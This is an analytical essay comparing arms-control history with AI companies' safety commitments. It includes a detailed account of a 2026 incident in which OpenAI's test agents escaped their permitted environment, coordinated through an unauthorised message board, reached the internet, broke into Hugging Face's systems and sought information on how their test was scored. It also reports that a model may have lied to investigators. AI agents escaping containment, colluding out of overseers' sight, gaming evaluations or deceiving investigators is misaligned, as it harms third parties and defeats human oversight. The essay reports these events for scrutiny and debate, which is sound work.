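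The convention has no inspections, so other members had little evidence of whether the Soviet Union was complying. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

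Cheating is much harder to detect under the Biological Weapons Convention than under the Montreal Protocol. CFC-11 spreads around the world, so anyone with the right instrument can measure it, but a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose commercial and military secrets.

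The treaty may still have discouraged other countries, and no government today openly claims a right to germ weapons. But the United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union, the government that most wanted such weapons, signed the treaty and built them anyway. People who propose modelling an AI treaty on arms control therefore need to explain how anyone would detect a violation.

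### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

At a news conference on March 21, 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). As a candidate in 1960, he had expected 10, 15 or 20 by the end of 1964 (remarks reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2003, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*).

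China became the fifth nuclear power in 1964, and today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful". The small number of nuclear states today therefore doesn't prove that he misjudged where the world was heading in 1963. Forecasts of AI doom on the present course are conditional in the same way, so successfully changing course would not refute them either. But Kennedy probably overestimated how many governments would want the bomb once they could build one. Sweden, for example, studied nuclear weapons for years and then decided against them.

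Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations with visits, cameras, seals and samples. If enough material for a bomb goes missing, the inspectors aim to notice before a country can turn it into a weapon. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

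Inspectors detect and report violations, and other governments decide how to respond. The system has failed at both stages. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, but the inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then obtained wider rights to visit undeclared sites, though only in countries that accept them. Inspectors found early on that North Korea's declaration was false, but the country still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

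Security guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany could build them but rely on an American promise of defence. Such promises also give the United States leverage. In the mid-1970s it warned South Korea that a plan to buy a plutonium plant would endanger their alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. Ukraine received weaker assurances, including one from Russia, when it agreed to give up its warheads in 1994. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, so a country offered similar terms now has good reason to doubt them.

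Non-proliferation also suited the two superpowers, since both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. They were much worse at limiting their own arsenals, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. The total has since fallen to about 12,000, largely because the Cold War ended and partly because of treaties.

### False alarms and expired limits

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons does not reduce the danger from those that already exist, and people have come close to using them by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo before Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, calmed him down. Others who were there remembered it less dramatically.

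On November 9, 1979, computers at the American air-defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it to his superiors as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

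In 2014 Chatham House, a British research institute, counted 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. These cases combine the two structures from the earlier argument about survival. Within an incident, any one of several safeguards may be enough to prevent nuclear use. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and even if he had passed on the warning, ground radars would soon have shown no missiles. But every incident has to end well. A system that handles 99 percent of dangerous alarms correctly has about a 12 percent chance of mishandling at least one of 13.

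New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the treaty's end left the two countries without a shared limit for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

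Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. The two sides still had not begun talks on a replacement by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but agreement on that principle does not limit any weapons.

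A pessimist can fairly point out that these governments have had eighty years to understand a danger that is easier to picture than anything AI might do. Yet they spent decades building a system of limits and then let it lapse. An optimist can respond that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

One difficulty with the optimist's point is that people can look back only on catastrophes that humanity survived. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1983, nobody would be here to count it as a failure. Survivors will therefore always find a record without human extinction, however lucky they have been.

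*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a toy model. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening, and observers have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among 100 such worlds, 50 escape the catastrophe and 50 suffer it, but only five of those 50 still have observers. Of the 55 worlds with observers, five have a catastrophe in their past, so observers who relied on that record would put the risk at about 9 percent instead of 50. If *P* is the real chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, observers underestimate the risk by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero.

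The bias is probably much smaller for nuclear war, because even a terrible war would likely leave survivors. If *Q* is 90 percent in the same example, observers would estimate the risk at 47 percent, which is close to the true figure. Eight decades without nuclear war are therefore real evidence that the yearly risk has not been very high, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a disaster that would leave nobody alive.

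*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) avoids the problem for disasters such as a collision that destroys the planet. If such disasters were common, almost all civilizations would arise early, before disaster struck. Earth formed rather late, which suggests that they are rare. But the method applies only to risks unrelated to human activity, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or AI.

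Records of near-misses correct part of the bias, because people survive near-misses and can write them down. The records give a rough idea of how often dangerous incidents occur, but much less information about how likely an incident is to end in disaster. A run of escapes puts an upper limit on that likelihood if the disaster would leave survivors. For example, if each of the 13 cases had carried a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, the world would have had only about a 5 percent chance of avoiding war in all of them. The real chance per incident was probably lower than 20 percent, though even 5 percent would have made at least one war about as likely as not. If the disaster would kill everyone, the escapes set no limit, because nobody could observe a different result. Investigators then have to examine each incident and judge how many safeguards were left.

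Those judgments could be wrong in either direction. Governments keep many incidents secret, and outsiders know far less about China's or Pakistan's record than about the American one. But a false alarm that officers dismissed within minutes may show that the checks worked, and writers who want to warn the public have a reason to describe it as a narrow escape.

Ozone and smallpox don't have this problem. If the Montreal Protocol had failed, people would have survived to record the increase in skin cancer, just as they can see that malaria and polio persist. The greater worry with these two cases is ordinary selection. Optimists cite them because they succeeded, much as Yudkowsky replaced one of his examples of inadequacy once hospitals had begun to solve it. The two cases refute the claim that institutions always fail, but a list of famous successes doesn't show how often institutions succeed.

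## Safety promises at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what became of them

Many of the precautions against dangerous AI are voluntary promises by companies. Pessimists treat the history of those promises as some of their best evidence that the people in charge lack the will to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic matter most here because both were founded partly out of worry about dangerous AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how it handled safety. If even these two companies don't keep their promises, pessimists see little reason to expect more from the others.

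### The board that could dismiss Altman

When OpenAI created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it left a nonprofit board in control and warned them that they might never see a return. Under OpenAI's charter, the board's main duty was to humanity. OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival.

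On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

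The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust had broken down, that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

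Pessimists conclude that a formal power to stop a company means little when its staff and main investor can take the work elsewhere. The other side can answer that the directors never told employees why they had acted, so employees had no safety reason to weigh against their shares and loyalty to colleagues. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a board halted a model that had failed its safety tests. But it does show that staff and the main investor could overrule the board, and halting a model would also threaten employees' shares.

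### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. Its leaders were Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over the four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its members into other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

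The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and excluded anything it acquired later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1 percent of the total after three years, which makes a failure to deliver harder to excuse. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, and OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to spread safety work through the whole company.

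For pessimists, this is a nearly ideal example of a lack of will, because OpenAI had specified the team, the task and the amount of compute. A defender can say that Leike soon resumed similar work at Anthropic, so the field did not lose him. A defender can also say that chips were scarce for every team, but that scarcity was the only reason the pledge mattered.

The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice. Until then, outsiders had judged the company partly by what its former employees said, while the agreements discouraged those employees from criticising it.

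### Rules that a company can rewrite

A safety framework is meant to settle hard decisions before a company has money at stake in them. For example, if tests suggest that a new model could, or nearly could, guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections in place before it releases the model or, in the most serious cases, before it continues training. The developer writes the rules and can change them at any time. It also runs most of the tests and judges the results.

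OpenAI's December 2023 framework rated models from low to critical risk and ruled out releasing any that remained above medium after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with one that allowed the release of models with "high" capabilities if the company judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI also wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune understood the change to mean that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

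OpenAI said that before using that clause it would confirm that the danger had really changed and then announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would still keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The clause has some logic, because withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equivalent one. But a company under pressure would judge for itself whether a rival's behaviour justified the adjustment.

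Outside experts disagreed about the revision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of models it had further trained for particular uses, though he was happy overall to see an update. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Others praised the clearer risk categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. That week OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

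### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs, and set protections for each level. PC Gamer quotes the central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. The policy allowed a major exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

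Later versions of Anthropic's policy gave the company more room to depart from its commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but stated in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise that it would define the tests for each safety level before it had built models at the level below.

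In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

The policy did lead to precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger filters and security. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Anthropic said the relevant threats did not depend on such thefts.

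On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to delay only in certain situations.

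| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
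| A rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A less careful rival is close behind | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation that worries pessimists most, as in Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind. Anthropic does say that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but it always had that freedom. The old promise was valuable because outsiders had the company's word that it would pause even when it didn't want to.

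The remaining promises also depend on knowing what rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and developers keep their best models and training methods secret from one another. A promise to be careful if everyone else is careful can work well when outsiders can check compliance, as they could by sampling the air for banned CFCs, but nobody can yet monitor AI laboratories that way.

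The new policy newly requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors, must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

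Many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes some who concluded that no AI company's safety commitment is worth anything. Critics also recalled employees telling them for years that the policy would bind the company. Defenders point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, that it explained the change openly, and that by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. For that last reason, nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the promise when doing so would have hurt the company.

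### Resignations and firings in the autumn of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "neither company is acting responsibly". Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days and that Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares.

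Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, reposted the message and agreed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is far below near-certain doom, but it is a remarkable thing for a senior employee to say about the technology his company sells.

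Forlini criticised Coxon for giving no documents, incidents or proposals that a regulator could act on. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that the post revealed no private information about either company. The post is good evidence of what an informed insider thought of his employers, and Coxon gave up a lot of money to say it. But it contains no new example of a danger that managers knew about and ignored.

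David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the trade publication Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is harder to interpret. On October 2, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive material, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation. The three later published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company defended its decision on October 9. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) gives both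 sides' accounts.

OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe what the researchers had done. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

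A company can have good reasons for strict confidentiality rules, including safety, since leaked training methods help careless rivals. Soares's 2022 list of requirements for survival includes not leaking. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three researchers broke a reasonable rule without seeing the messages. The effect on other employees may matter more. If OpenAI's employees now fear losing their jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator, evaluators will learn less, whether or not the three broke a reasonable rule.

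### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows in more detail how much a company will let outsiders see. Much of it concerns the threshold in Anthropic's policy for when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The company rewrote the definition in April and again in July 2026, noting that the threshold had been hard to specify.

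METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its next report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from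 the models in use in July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, updated the estimate. From August to October, Anthropic showed the evaluators internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and let them interview researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed by October, though they were quite unsure how much.

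Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said he shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify.

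Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Publishing a technique that speeds up AI research would shorten everyone's timelines, which pessimists want to avoid. But a company about to sell shares to the public also has commercial reasons to hide the same information, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the findings make the situation look grim, but praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them.

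Earlier arrangements gave Anthropic more control. It could have vetoed publication of a review of another part of the August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR provides some independent protection, since it publicly disagreed with a company that controlled its access. But it worked from Anthropic's records and did not try the unreleased models itself, so an error in those records could mislead both the company and its evaluator.

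Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, argued on November 6 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic had told investors in a filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's policy does not require a pause when a model crosses the threshold. It does require outsiders to review any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model, and the promises to delay apply if their other conditions are met.

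Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if that projection is too simple, a company that publishes risk reports every three to six months could be describing models it has already replaced.

### Broken promises without careless people

Pessimists infer from these episodes that the people in charge do not care enough, but competition explains many of the same facts even if they do care. Suppose that careless companies would drop a promise like Anthropic's 90 percent of the time, and that careful companies facing ruthless rivals would drop it 70 percent of the time. Someone who initially gave a 50 percent chance that Anthropic was careless should then raise it to only 56 percent after Anthropic dropped the promise.

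The distinction matters much more for predicting the effect of a law than for predicting what companies will do if nothing changes. Without a law, a careful executive in a race may release the same model as a careless one, and Yudkowsky's theory of bad equilibria does not require anyone to be wicked. If Anthropic gave up its promise because others would not stop, a rule binding all developers could restore it. Anthropic argues that the best solution is for outside bodies to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. Companies that did not care about safety would resist such a rule or look for ways around it.

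In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts catastrophe within a few years but recommends laws far too modest to prevent it. Hashim adds that Amodei warns about undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic.

Competition explains some of these episodes better than others. It accounts fairly well for Anthropic's decision on pausing, since Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused. It is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team, because OpenAI was already in a race when it made the pledge and had chosen the amount itself. It is weaker still as an excuse for the wording of Anthropic's August report, because telling the public that the speedup was "roughly two" would not have revealed any technique.

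Companies have also made real sacrifices for safety. Besides Anthropic's precautions in 2025, OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after poor results in alignment tests. Those decisions contradict the theory that companies never sacrifice anything for safety. But the companies gave up weeks or months, and a company willing to do that might still refuse a sacrifice that would make it lose the race.

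### Why candid companies look worse

Nearly everything in this record comes from companies that published policies, let in outside evaluators or employed people who spoke up. Two hypothetical companies might each have ten serious safety problems in a year. If the first published seven and only one leaked from the second, newspaper readers would think the first company much more dangerous, and the second would learn that it benefits from staying silent.

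Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the report's disclosures alarming but came away slightly more hopeful, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. He noted that this hope assumes the company was not leaving out the worst.

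In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, published its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. Other developers have broken promises too. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and xAI missed its own deadline for finishing a safety framework.

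Such indexes have the opposite bias from news coverage. They rely mainly on public information, so companies that publish little score badly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some of those 11 may have excellent security they prefer not to describe, and others may have almost none.

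The two biases make it hard to rank the companies, but neither suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are worse than the rest of the industry at keeping their word. Their broken promises are probably a fair guide to what companies do under the present rules, and may even make the industry look slightly better than it is. No developer scored higher than a D in the index's existential safety category, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

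## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was safe. The incident bears on civilizational inadequacy mainly because people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times in the six weeks before the break-in, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

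### What staff knew beforehand

In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they should have had no access. OpenAI disclosed this in a technical report on August 26 but did not say whom the team had told. About two weeks earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported, based on what OpenAI had said so far, that staff did not notice the agents' behaviour for weeks.

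On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and learned that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and brought it down. Responders then found that an unauthorised user had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had come across it eight days earlier.

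By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and they did most of the harm at Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was responsible. It had also contacted law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a new alarm about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents' activity. A day later they realised the agents were probably the attackers, and on July 21 OpenAI told the public. One of the main findings, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, is that OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

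OpenAI conceded in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

Much of this looks like a failure to pass on information. One team saw the message board in May, responders saw it in June, and the leaders who approved the July repairs apparently had not heard of it. Soares asks a developer's staff here to spot the warning signs and to get someone to act on them, and OpenAI's staff did only the first.

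The June 27 decision is harder to excuse, because the people who made it knew that agents were communicating without permission and using the message board to get around the network. OpenAI has not published their reasons. Unlike the managers in Yudkowsky's DeepMind story, they had the obvious remedy of stopping the test.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on much of its training but not on the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

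### Six days on site

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report. OpenAI published the report about a month later.

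OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They published their own findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which also details the terms of their access. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, for a total of six days.

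OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions for the review, including which models had taken part and whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the misconduct.

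The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its planned repairs, the events of May, or what happened after July 13, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The outside researchers therefore did not examine why staff let the tests continue, the most important question for judging the institution. The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what and when.

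Wijk and colleagues also could not run the model that had done most of the damage, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The three had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them admitting they could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

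OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The evaluators wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. But they stood by their conclusions.

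The public still learned far more from this arrangement than from the WilmerHale inquiry. The METR and Redwood researchers read about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and published 91 pages of their own. They also found that during the attack the agents were mainly looking for information about how their test was scored, whereas most people had assumed they were after the answers.

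No law required OpenAI to give anyone this access, and Platformer notes that the company did not have to publish so much detail either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena that week. Prosecutors have some power to compel answers, so an attorney general, unlike METR, can ask about the decision of June 27 without OpenAI's agreement.

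Soon afterwards, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers and traced them to OpenAI's agents. They had been searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents, without any help from OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the activity dated from May and that OpenAI officials had known of it for weeks without making it public. Researchers then found traces on other sites, according to Fortune (2026).

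### What OpenAI stopped, and what it restarted

On July 25 OpenAI halted all work on the unreleased model behind most of the intrusion. It announced wider measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, described the pause as covering much of the company's model development, while OpenAI later wrote of "certain frontier training".

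On August 7 OpenAI said it was pausing any internal work with its next model, Astra, that did not yet meet stricter security rules. One reason was the break-in, and another was early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The most lasting burden on OpenAI may be the monitoring it now requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Because the company is short of chips, monitoring leaves less computing power for other work. Its Superalignment team had earlier struggled to get enough for its research.

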